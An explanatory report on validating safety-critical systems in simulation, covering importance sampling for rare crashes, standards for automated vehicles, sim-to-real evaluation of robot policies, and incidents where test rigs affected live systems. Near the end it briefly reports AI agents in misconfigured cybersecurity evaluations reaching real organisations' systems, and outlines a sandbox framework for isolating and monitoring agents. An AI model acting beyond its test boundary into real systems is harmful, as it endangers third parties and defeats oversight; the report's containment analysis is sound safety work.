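Testers can deliberately present some inputs more or less often than they occur in real operation, as long as they know by how much and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

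Suppose that in a real warehouse a pallet falls into the robot's path on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits it 2% of the time. That makes two collisions per million trips, so a rig that copied real frequencies would run 500,000 trips per collision. The engineer instead makes a pallet fall on half of all trips. In 1,000 trips there are about 500 falling pallets and ten collisions. Each collision then counts only as much as

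w = real probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002,

and the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, again two per million.

In general, if the test draws situation x with probability q(x) where the real probability is P(x), the estimate from n runs is

F ≈ (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

DriveFI and Avis also look for dangerous moments, but they don't weight what they find by how likely it is to occur, so they produce lists of bugs and hazards rather than failure rates.

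The method can go wrong in several ways. If the robot also hit something on a trip without a falling pallet, that collision would have a weight of about 2, nearly 10,000 times that of the others, and would dominate the result. The engineer therefore has to guess roughly which situations cause failures. If the test never includes some dangerous situation, the estimate leaves it out. If pallets fall on one trip in 2,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and no number of rig runs would reveal the error.

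### Training traffic to be dangerous

Importance sampling is harder in traffic, where many vehicles make many decisions, most of which don't matter. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when simulated drivers should behave dangerously (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, University of Michigan, *Nature*, 2023).

The team first built a traffic model from recordings of ordinary driving. Ten times a second, each simulated vehicle either changes lane or applies one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking, with probabilities based on the recordings. The network receives the vehicles' positions and speeds, and sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in front of the tested car. The others drive normally. If the probability that a real driver would cut in at that moment is 0.0001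 and the network raises it to 0.1, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The network learned by trial and error. Its reward was lower when crashes carried large weights, because large weights make the estimate unreliable. Ordinary training failed because crashes were so rare that the network had almost nothing to learn from. The team solved this by discarding the time steps when nothing the other vehicles did could affect the risk of a crash. For a 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, that was 99.78% of all time steps.

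On this stretch, a simple driving model crashed about 1.6 times per ten million runs in natural traffic and 3.2 times per thousand runs in the trained traffic. To estimate the natural crash rate to within 30%, the team needed 190 million runs in natural traffic but only 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but they carried unequal weights, so the team needed about 290 of them to match the precision of 30 natural ones. For trips of 25 km, the trained traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 940.

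These figures don't include the simulation needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. The trained traffic worked for a second driving model without retraining, so developers could train it once and use it in several tests.

A saving of this size would matter a great deal on a HIL bench. Dividing 3,400 years by 2,000 leaves less than two.

### How far the traffic model can be trusted

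The paper's largest claimed reduction in testing, a factor of about 100,000, comes from two test tracks where a real Lincoln reacted to simulated vehicles. The team needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 20 million or more in natural traffic. But the team used a simplified traffic model for these tests, because the detailed one would have needed around 10,000 laps even with the accelerated method. The car also received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the crash rates don't account for mistakes in recognising vehicles from camera images.

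Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with those from the natural traffic model. They checked this against 234 million natural runs, and the weighted crash rates matched for each crash type. At the natural crash rate, those runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison by type is rough.

Even an estimate that agrees with the model may not match real traffic. The weights depend on how often real drivers cut in dangerously or brake for no reason, and recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples. If the model makes such behaviour ten times too rare, the estimated crash rate may be wrong by a similar factor, however precise it looks. The study also covered only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles. Rain, glare and broken sensors would each need their own probabilities, and there is no good data for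 some of them.

A limited number of real runs can correct a simulator's average error, and robot researchers combine simulated and real trials for this purpose. But real runs seldom include the rare events that account for most of the risk.

### What standards accept from simulation

Standards bodies and regulators accept simulated tests as part of the evidence, and mostly leave developers to justify how much weight the results deserve.

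ISO 26262, the main safety standard for faults in car electronics, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can calculate from component data. For software, it mainly prescribes development and testing methods, and it includes HIL rigs among the test environments. Developers must consider whether an error in a test tool could hide a fault in the product, and how likely they are to notice the error. If they could easily miss it, they must qualify the tool, for example by validating it. Qualification is a sensible check on a simulator that miscalculates, but it doesn't by itself show that a plant model has the right friction.

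The standard also lets manufacturers reuse a part based on its service record. For the most dangerous functions, they must show with 70% confidence that the part has less than one relevant incident per billion hours. By the formula from the start, this takes 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, because e^(−1.2) is about 30%. The hours have to come from vehicles in service, so only a mass-produced part could accumulate enough.

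UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. If a developer uses simulation as evidence, the safety case has to explain why the simulation is valid for that purpose. That explanation can cover the friction problem if the developer or an independent assessor thinks of it.

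### The European and United Nations rules

The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. They suggest 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target, which is one in ten million hours and would take the 30 million hours of the earlier example to demonstrate by testing alone. Manufacturers can use simulation for part of the evidence, but have to justify it under five headings:

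- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces measured data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience its users need
- whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment

The United Nations adopted its own framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Japan's representative explained, in session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks.

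Manufacturers have to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are each credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, and that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its simulator is accurate enough, and an official has to judge that argument.

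As of October 2026, the text for countries that approve vehicles before sale was not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other text applies only in countries that choose to bring it into their own law. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the text as law, though it may influence American regulators. A follow-up working group is due to meet in The Hague in December. GlobalAutoRegs' copy of the agenda lists the guidance document and end-to-end driving systems.

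Monitoring after release can supply the hours that testing can't. If 10,000 cars each drive 3,000 hours in a year, they accumulate 30 million hours under real conditions, and the evidence doesn't depend on the accuracy of a traffic model. But passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and if the software is updated partway through, some of those hours come from a different controller.

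## Testing learned robot policies against simulators and world models, 2024 to 2026

Each round of training changes a learned policy slightly, so developers have to test it again. Testing on a real robot is slow because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies base their success rates on a small number of real trials, for example 20 to 40. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 30 trials, its true success rate could be from about 41% to 77%. Researchers have therefore tried to move most of the trials into simulation.

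Many of the tested policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the box", and output movements for a robot arm. They usually output movements in *chunks*, often of 16 to 50, and the robot carries out some or all of a chunk before the network processes new images.

### Pictures and contact forces

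A rig can test the warehouse robot's controller by simulating a single distance, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model needs simulated images. Several of these policies use colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, each made up of about 150,000 numbers. Training determines which of those numbers affect the arm, and the engineers who build the rig usually don't know which ones do. A slightly wrong shadow may make no difference, or it may make the gripper close in the wrong place.

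The plant model also has to get contact right. A driving controller mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot arm has to grip, push and stack them. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 0.3 kg cup from two sides, each with a force F, and the friction coefficient is μ. The cup stays in the gripper if

2 · μ · F ≥ m · g = 0.3 × 9.81 ≈ 2.9 N.

With a friction coefficient of 0.5 in the simulator, a 4 N squeeze can support a weight of 4.0 N, so the policy lifts the cup. If the real cup is smoother and the coefficient is only 0.3, the same squeeze supports only 2.4 N and the cup slips.

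Small errors also grow during a run. If the simulated gripper touches a block 5 mm too far to the left, the block may turn instead of sliding. Every later image then differs from what the real camera would have recorded, and the policy responds to those images.

### Physics simulators, reconstructed scenes and world models

A *physics simulator*, such as MuJoCo or NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, calculates forces and movements from equations and draws camera images from 3D models. Engineers can set the friction of a cup and start as many runs as they like from the same position. But someone has to model every object, and the images tend to look artificial.

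Engineers can make the images more realistic by reconstructing the scene from photographs or scans. Badithela and colleagues used software that produces a 3D model of an object from a single photograph. They also covered the simulated table with the texture of the real one and imported a 3D scan of the background. A reconstructed scene still needs a physics simulator to move things, and someone has to choose properties such as friction because a photograph doesn't show how heavy or slippery an object is.

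A world model replaces a simulator's equations and 3D models with a neural network. The network learns from recordings of a robot's camera images and actions, then predicts the next images from the current ones and an action. Nobody has to model the objects, which helps with ropes and piles of small things that are hard to describe with equations. But the network contains no friction value that an engineer could look up or correct, and a cup may vanish between two predicted frames.

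In each case, computer-generated images replace the camera's output, as in signal injection, so the tests don't cover the lens or exposure control. The tests are well contained because the commands move only a simulated arm, but it is much less certain that the results transfer to the real robot.

### Measuring agreement with the real robot

Developers often use simulation to choose between versions of a policy. For this purpose, a simulator can be useful even if all its success rates are too low, as long as better policies get higher scores. Suppose three policies have these success rates:

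| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The most common measure of agreement is the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 if the simulated success rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. Here it is 0.92, although the simulator wrongly ranks C above B. The correlation doesn't show how much worse a policy a developer might choose because of that mistake. It can also change a lot by chance when all the policies perform about equally well.

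Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced a second measure for these reasons, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each pair of policies i and j, with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the violation is

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

MMRV takes the largest violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

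MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

In the example, the simulator ranks A correctly against both of the others, so A's largest violation is 0. It swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.1, so each of them has a violation of 0.1:

MMRV = (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.067

If the simulator had given A a score of 0.20, below both B and C, a developer who trusted it would discard A, the best policy. The largest violations would be 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C, and MMRV would rise to 0.37.

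Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. If the real rates were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, simulated rates of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 would still give a perfect correlation and an MMRV of zero. A developer can therefore use these measures to choose between policies, but not to decide whether a policy is good enough to work near people.

### SIMPLER and a later comparison

The 2024 paper also presented SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two common research robots. Li, Hsu and colleagues wanted the scenes to be just realistic enough to rank policies correctly, because exact copies of real rooms take a lot of work to build. The policies had been trained on real recordings, so the simulator had to resemble the conditions in those recordings.

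The team first corrected the simulated arm's movement. It took recordings of the real arm, sent the same commands to the simulated one, and measured how far the two paths diverged in position and rotation. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the paths matched as closely as possible. This adjustment does not correct the simulated friction between the gripper and a cup.

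For SIMPLER's images, Li, Hsu and colleagues used a photograph of the real scene as the background and applied textures from real photographs to the simulated objects. In about 1,500 test runs, the simulated and real results of several policies correlated strongly. The simulated scenes also reproduced how sensitive the policies were to changes in their surroundings. The team intended SIMPLER to give developers quick feedback between real tests, not to replace them.

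*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer sets of simulated tests, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers ran five newer VLAs on nine tabletop tasks matched between simulation and reality. They also varied the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, and the objects themselves. They made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones in total. The table gives the averages over these changes. The *rank correlation* compares only the order of the policies.

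| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER came last, but the real robot was a different type from the one in its original test. Its average also leaves out unfamiliar objects, which it doesn't support. When only the appearance of the scene changed, SIMPLER had the best rank correlation of the three, 0.700 against 0.600 for REALM. Its MMRV was still more than twice REALM's, because the pairs it ranked in the wrong order differed more in real performance.

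With five policies, a random ranking reaches a rank correlation of 0.7 or better about 12% of the time, so a result for a single kind of change is weak evidence. The real success rates are also uncertain, since each comes from about 45 runs. The researchers warn against reading the table as a definitive ranking of simulators.

The study also examined whether simulators reveal the same weaknesses as tests on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by objects in new positions. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new positions reduced performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. A team that relied on VLA-Arena might spend its time fixing the less serious problem.

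Extra training in the simulator, with ten demonstrations per task, raised the rank correlation between REALM's results and real-world results from 0.700 to 0.875. With twenty demonstrations, REALM reproduced the policies' real-world weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks. Extra training also changes the policy, so the simulator no longer tests exactly the one the developers started with.

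### R2S-Eval: two versions of every policy

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each policy, one on real data and one on simulated data. They tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on seven tasks, such as stacking blocks or standing a fallen cup upright, using a two-armed humanoid robot with four cameras. They scanned most of the real objects to get 3D models with realistic surfaces, and calibrated the simulated cameras to match the real ones.

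The researchers produced the simulated training data by replaying the commands from 3,525 real demonstrations in the simulator. A small error in an object's starting position could make the gripper miss, so the software shifted the object by up to 1 cm in each direction and tried again, for up to eight attempts in all. With these retries, about 98% of the replays succeeded. This is a practical way to collect training data, but the retries can hide errors in the simulated contact. The simulator used its default friction coefficient of 0.5 for the objects.

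The team then ran each real version 20 times per task and each simulated version 200 times. Real and simulated success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by 7.0 points at most. The largest difference came from π0, a widely used VLA, which put a ball in a cup in 45% of real trials and 52% of simulated ones. π0's success rate was higher in simulation than in reality on all seven tasks.

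These differences are surprisingly small. If a policy's true success rate is 60%, its score in 20 trials will differ from that by about 9 points on average, by chance alone. Even a perfect simulator should therefore disagree with the real results by about that much, but the average difference for the three stronger policies was only 2.5 points. This could happen if the team had spread the starting positions evenly, so that every set of trials had the same mix of easy and hard ones, but the paper describes the positions as random. The broad ranking is more convincing, because the three stronger policies succeeded in 54 to 66% of real trials and the three weaker ones in 2 to 7%.

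Training two versions limits what the test can predict. For example, the real version may have learned to squeeze cups too hard while the simulated version has not. Wang, Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions may behave differently, and use the simulator only to rank policies.

The researchers also wanted to compare policies with similar success rates, since one robot may place a block smoothly while another may drop it first. They had AI models describe videos of the simulated runs and choose the better of two. The models' choices agreed with the majority of three human judges about 92% of the time. But a video shows excessive grip force only if something visibly bends or slips.

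### PiL-World: the policy inside a generated video

A world model can test the policy that controls the real robot, without a second version. Researchers have often checked world models by giving them a recorded series of actions and comparing the predicted video with the real one. As in log replay, the policy then never has to respond to the results of its own actions. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, closed the loop for a two-armed robot controlled by π0:

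1. The policy receives the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It outputs a chunk of 50 actions.
2. The software takes every third action up to the 45th, which makes 15. For each one it calculates where the grippers would appear in the head camera's image and draws them there as markers.
3. From the markers, the instruction, the current images and five earlier frames, the world model generates the next 15 frames for every camera.
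4. The last of these frames becomes the policy's new input, and the next round begins. A test has up to five rounds.

The policy also needs new joint positions, which the software copies from the last action used. Like the mock component in ros2_control, the software therefore assumes that the arm has reached the commanded position. A real arm pushing against a heavy box may stop short, and its joint sensors would show this.

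The policy had learned only from successful demonstrations, but the team trained the world model on both successes and failures. A world model trained only on successful grasps might well generate a cup rising with the gripper even when the gripper had missed it.

For each test, the real robot and the world model started from the same images and instruction. Three people judged whether each run succeeded and marked the first obvious error in each generated video, such as a vanishing object or a floating block. The table compares PiL-World with an earlier world model, Ctrl-World.

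| Task | Real success | PiL-World | Ctrl-World | Share of PiL-World's video before an obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% | 83.3% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% | 83.9% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 43.0% |

PiL-World reduced the average gap between simulated and real success rates from 63.2 to 12.0 points. When the team added versions of the policy from other stages of training, the simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.94. The method seems good enough to identify the better version, at least on these three tasks.

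Block stacking was the hardest task, probably because a tower falls if the contact is slightly wrong. On average, an obvious error appeared less than halfway through those videos, so many verdicts depended on what happened after the physics had become unrealistic. Using human judges also reduces the saving, although nobody has to reset the blocks between trials.

### The Interactive World Simulator: one frame at a time

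*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that generates one frame at a time. It compresses the recent images into a smaller set of numbers. A network predicts the next set from these and the robot's actions, and a second network turns the prediction back into an image for the policy. The simulator then adds the prediction to the recent history and drops the oldest entry.

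Small errors can build up because each prediction becomes part of the next input. The team therefore added a little noise to the history during training so the network would learn to handle imperfect images. The simulator ran for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on a single desktop graphics card, though its images were only 128 × 128 pixels. The robot data has ten steps a second, so the simulator can run in real time, as a hardware-in-the-loop rig must.

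Each task needed about 600 recordings of the robot handling the objects, which one person could collect in around six hours. The team then tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks that included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up small pieces. Every policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the simulator and in reality, and the simulated and real scores correlated strongly.

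On three of the four tasks, policies tended to do slightly better in the simulator than on the real robot. Overestimating performance is worse for safety than underestimating it, which was PiL-World's error. The 20 arrangements also came from the range that the world model had been trained on, so the results don't show how it handles unfamiliar objects, which caused the most trouble for real policies in the nine-task comparison.

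### Correcting simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator is too optimistic by a steady amount, developers can measure that amount and subtract it. They run some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. The estimated real success rate is

estimate = S + (R_pair − S_pair)

Here S is the average of the many simulated runs, and R_pair and S_pair are the real and simulated averages of the paired trials. Suppose 1,000 simulated runs average 0.70, and 50 paired trials average 0.56 on the robot and 0.68 in the simulator. The simulator was 0.12 too high on the pairs, so

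estimate = 0.70 + (0.56 − 0.68) = 0.58.

The 50 real trials alone would have given 0.56. The correction removes the simulator's average error, and the 1,000 runs can make the result more precise. They help more when the policy succeeds and fails in the same situations in the simulator as on the robot.

In the example, the robot succeeded in 28 of the 50 pairs and the simulator in 34. If they disagreed in only six pairs, each time because the robot failed where the simulator succeeded, the estimate has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, compared with ±14 for the real trials alone. But the same totals could come from 20 disagreements, 13 in which only the simulator succeeded and 7 in which only the robot did. The margin would then be ±17 points, wider than for the real trials alone, so the developers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

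There is a simple rule for this. Let σ² be the variance of the results, assume that it is the same for real and simulated trials, and let ρ be their correlation across the pairs. The variance of the differences is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is greater than 0.5. With a very large number of simulated runs, the correction therefore helps only above that correlation.

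Badithela and colleagues tried the method, which they call SureSim, with a robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. A single simulated run predicted a real one poorly because moving an object slightly could change the outcome. So they averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, shifting the object within a 2 cm square.

For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulated ones, the width of the range of plausible success rates fell from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real tests than real-only testing to reach the same precision. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed just over 20% fewer. When the team used only starting positions that were easy for π0, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation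 didn't help.

The method's guarantee assumes that the paired situations are a random sample of those in the larger simulation. The extra simulated objects came from a public collection of about 2,100 models, so the team had to assume that its 120 toys were representative of them. The correction also applies to only one policy at a time, because another policy may exploit different errors in the simulator. It estimates an average, which gives little information about rare failures. By the 3/T rule, even 50 real trials without a failure would only put the failure rate below 6%.

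### The delay that a paused simulator hides

A VLA is a large network, and it takes time to calculate its next chunk of actions. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 150 ms for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 206 ms for the smaller SmolVLA. A cup on a conveyor belt moving at 0.2 m/s travels 3 cm in 150 ms, so the robot's gripper may miss it.

Many simulators pause until the policy has returned its actions. *RAVEL* (2026), which presents a faster way to run VLAs, used two benchmarks that do this. The cup doesn't move during the pause, so a policy scores the same whether it takes 150 ms or two seconds. This lets researchers measure how well a policy handles objects separately from how fast it runs, but the score doesn't predict what happens at the conveyor. PiL-World's loop also leaves out the delay, because the policy and the world model take turns.

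Researchers can restore the delay by converting it into simulated steps. *VLALagBench* (2026) converts a delay of 100 ms at 20 steps a second into two steps. During those steps, the robot either stands still, which wastes time, or continues with the remaining actions from its previous chunk, which are based on older images. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) makes a similar change to RoboTwin, a simulator that normally pauses. DASH's method of continuing to act raised the success rate by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points over waiting, depending on model size.

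The same policy with the same delay could also get different scores under different scoring rules. *VLALagBench* extends the time limit to make up for the steps spent waiting, so a slow policy doesn't fail just by running out of time, while *Same Path, Less Time* counts those steps.

A slow simulator can make a policy's delay seem shorter than it would be on the real robot, even when the two run side by side. If the simulator needs 200 ms to calculate and draw a step that represents 50 ms, a policy that takes 150 ms finishes within one step, although on the real robot it would need three. *Urgent Actions Go First* (2026) avoids this by giving the policy a fixed amount of computing time per action, however long the simulator takes. *Reflex* (2026) measures the policy's delay in the real world and converts it using the simulator's speed relative to real time.

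These corrections are only as accurate as the delay measurement they use. *RAVEL* reports the median delay on a desktop graphics card, and *Urgent Actions Go First* reports delays on a data-centre processor that was running nothing else. A robot's own computer may be slower, share its memory with the camera software, or slow down when it gets hot. If one calculation in fifty takes 400 ms, the median barely changes, but the cup moves 8 cm during that calculation.

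A hardware-in-the-loop test with the robot's own computer would include these variations, but the simulation would have to run in real time. The humanoid in *R2S-Eval* has four cameras that each record 30 images a second, so a test rig would have about 33 ms to render one image for each camera. *DASH* and *VLALagBench* also include trials on physical robots, where the delays are real but the arm can hit something.

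Engineers can measure the delay separately by sending recorded images to the robot's computer and logging when each chunk of actions comes out. Recordings work because the calculation takes about the same time whether or not the images respond to the arm. Engineers can then add the measured delays, including the rare long ones, to the simulator. They also have to add the time the real camera needs to expose and transmit each image, since the recordings bypass the camera.

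## When the test setup itself did harm: leaks between simulated and live systems, 1979 to 2026

Real hardware makes the delays in a test realistic, but it also gives the test more ways to affect the outside world. The three main ones are simulated inputs entering a system that is in service, outputs that are live when everyone believes they are dead, and stored energy escaping from the rig without any command.

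All three could happen with the warehouse robot. A simulated report that aisle 4 is clear could reach the computer that directs the other robots, and that computer might then send one into the aisle while someone is working there. A technician could disconnect the drive motors but forget the lift. And if only the motor holds up the robot's fork, the fork could come down when someone switches off the power as a precaution.

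### Simulated missiles in a live warning system

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, ran its missile-warning computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers processed data from sensors around the world and sent warnings to command posts in both countries. On 9 November 1979 they reported a mass attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, traces the alarm to simulated data that had entered the live system by mistake.

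According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data flowed into the operational side of the system for three minutes. NORAD needed eight minutes after the data first appeared to conclude confidently that no attack was under way. Air defence fighters and the emergency command post aircraft took off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings.

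According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and newspapers distorted the event by reporting that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The official inquiry never fully explained how the data reached the live system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact failure of the machine that generated and recorded messages. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

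Whatever kind of error caused the leak, simulated attack data could reach the live warning system because the test computer was connected to it. The military first banned connecting the two without advance coordination and warning, but that rule depended on people following it. NORAD then built a separate facility in Colorado Springs for developing and testing its software. GAO judged that this should prevent a repeat, which seems right, because a mistake at the separate site would have no direct path into the warning system.

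However, some tests have to use the live system. In June 1980 a faulty component in a communications computer produced false signs of an attack, and did so again three days later during operational testing. NORAD's remedies included more error checking of outgoing messages and a new format for the messages used to test the lines. These messages have to travel over the real lines, so only their content can distinguish them from real warnings.

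The warehouse could use the same method and put a "simulated" mark in every message from the rig. Every receiver would then have to check for the mark, and a single program that did not check could act on the false data.

### A drill with two live missiles

On the morning of 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy corvette was in port in Kaohsiung, waiting for inspectors for its annual drill. One of its four Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missiles launched and went through a fishing boat 40 nautical miles away. It killed the captain and injured the three other crew members, according to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016).

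The navy had test and training simulators to make such drills safe. With one at a launch position, the crew could go through the whole launch procedure there without firing a missile. The launch order reached each position through a removable connector. The ship had only two simulators, so the crew should have fitted only two connectors.

The Control Yuan's *調查報告*, an investigation report by Taiwan's government watchdog, describes what happened instead:

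1. The crew fitted simulators at positions 1 and 2. They put connectors on both simulators and also on the live missiles at positions 3 and 4.
2. A display on the missile console malfunctioned. A sergeant removed all four connectors and left them in the radar room.
3. A second sergeant found them there and fitted all four again, with no officer present.
4. After the crew had repaired the display, the chief in charge of fire control told the second sergeant to enter two simulated targets. The console was in combat mode, not training mode. The chief then left the room.
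5. The sergeant, now alone, practised the launch procedure. He chose a mode in which several missiles reach their targets at the same time, and the system automatically selected missiles 1 and 3.

The simulator at position 1 stopped its launch order, as it should. Position 3 had a connector and a live missile, which launched. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that the navy said the drill was only meant to simulate the launch of one missile.

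The ship had not left the socket on every live missile empty. Without a connector to carry the order, missile 3 would presumably have stayed in place, regardless of the console's mode or who was in the room. The other safeguards were four rules, all of which the crew broke that morning. They had to sign for the connectors, have an officer watch if they ever fitted one to a live missile, use training mode, and work in pairs.

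All four rules depended on the same few people, so they were not separate layers of protection. Those people had a busy schedule and shared a wrong idea of what the drill required, and the sergeant at the console had slept for about four hours.

Some crews had wrongly connected live missiles in earlier drills too. The Control Yuan checked how many connectors the twelve ships of this class had drawn for their annual drills since 2014. Ten ships had drawn two. The other two ships, apparently including this one, had drawn four or five and connected live missiles to show inspectors that the whole system was ready, and the inspectors had let them pass. Until 2013 the inspectors' score sheet had specified the simulator and training mode, but later versions dropped that wording.

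After the accident, the navy banned crews from using the connectors and simulators separately. It also said it would redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches. A redesign could do more than the ban, for example by using a drill connector that fits only the simulator. A court convicted three members of the navy, and the Taipei Times' *Three jailed for deadly missile blunder* (2017) gives their sentences as 14 months to two years.

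Each output of a robot rig should be traced separately. The simulator at position 1 worked perfectly but had no effect on position 3. Similarly, a bench that intercepts commands to a robot's wheels does not block commands to its lift or gripper.

### Energy that needs no command

In July 2007 the American aerospace company Scaled Composites was testing rocket equipment in Mojave, California. The test was meant to run nitrous oxide, which helps the fuel burn, through the system without lighting a motor. The nitrous oxide exploded, killing three employees and injuring three others. California's workplace-safety agency later fined the company.

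The Mojave test stand had no simulated world, but iron birds and power rigs also store energy, in pressurised hydraulics, spinning machines and charged capacitors. A software flag that blocks ignition would not have helped in Mojave, because the accident could happen without a wrong command. The people needed to be farther from the tank or behind a wall strong enough to protect them.

A warehouse robot holds less energy, but enough to hurt someone. Suppose the robot has a mass of 300 kg, its fork holds a 500 kg load 1.5 m above the floor, and its battery stores 50 ampere-hours at 48 V:

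- moving at 2 m/s: ½ × 300 × 2² = 600 J
- raised load: 500 × 9.81 × 1.5 ≈ 7,400 J
- battery: 48 × 50 × 3,600 ≈ 8.6 million J

The battery stores by far the most energy, but in normal use it can release it only gradually. A short circuit could release it much faster, so the battery needs a fuse close to its terminals. The raised load is the more immediate danger because it can fall in about half a second.

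Switching a robot off doesn't remove the energy stored in its motion, raised parts or hydraulic pressure. The vehicle that Bostelman and colleagues tested had no mechanical brake and kept rolling after an emergency stop. Many robots have spring-applied brakes that engage when the power fails, which makes switching off much safer. On a lift without such a brake, switching off can let the load fall. The simplest precaution is to release the stored energy before the test, by lowering the fork to the floor or relieving the hydraulic pressure.

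### The eight parts of an AI sandbox

Leaks also occur in tests without robots or other machinery. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how misconfigured tests of its AI models, which were acting as software agents, reached the real systems of three organisations.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), from Fujitsu Research of Europe, proposes a single framework for testing software agents and physical machines. It defines a sandbox as a controlled environment with explicit means of isolating the tested system, monitoring it, intervening and recording evidence. By this definition, a simulator with no meaningful boundary isn't a sandbox, however realistic it is.

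They describe a sandbox S by eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

The right-hand column applies each part to a rig for the warehouse robot.

| Part | Meaning | Example on the rig |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The controller and its braking software |
| E | Environment | The plant model of the robot, aisle and pallet |
| B | Boundary | Disconnected motors, a separate network, a fence |
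| C | Variables the tester controls | Pallet distance, speed, floor friction, injected faults |
| M | Monitoring | Records of scans, commands and motor voltage |
| I | Means of intervention | Emergency stop, reset, watchdog |
| A | Evidence kept afterwards | Logs, software versions, calibration files |
| R | Remaining risk | A fork that drops, a message that escapes, a wrong friction value |

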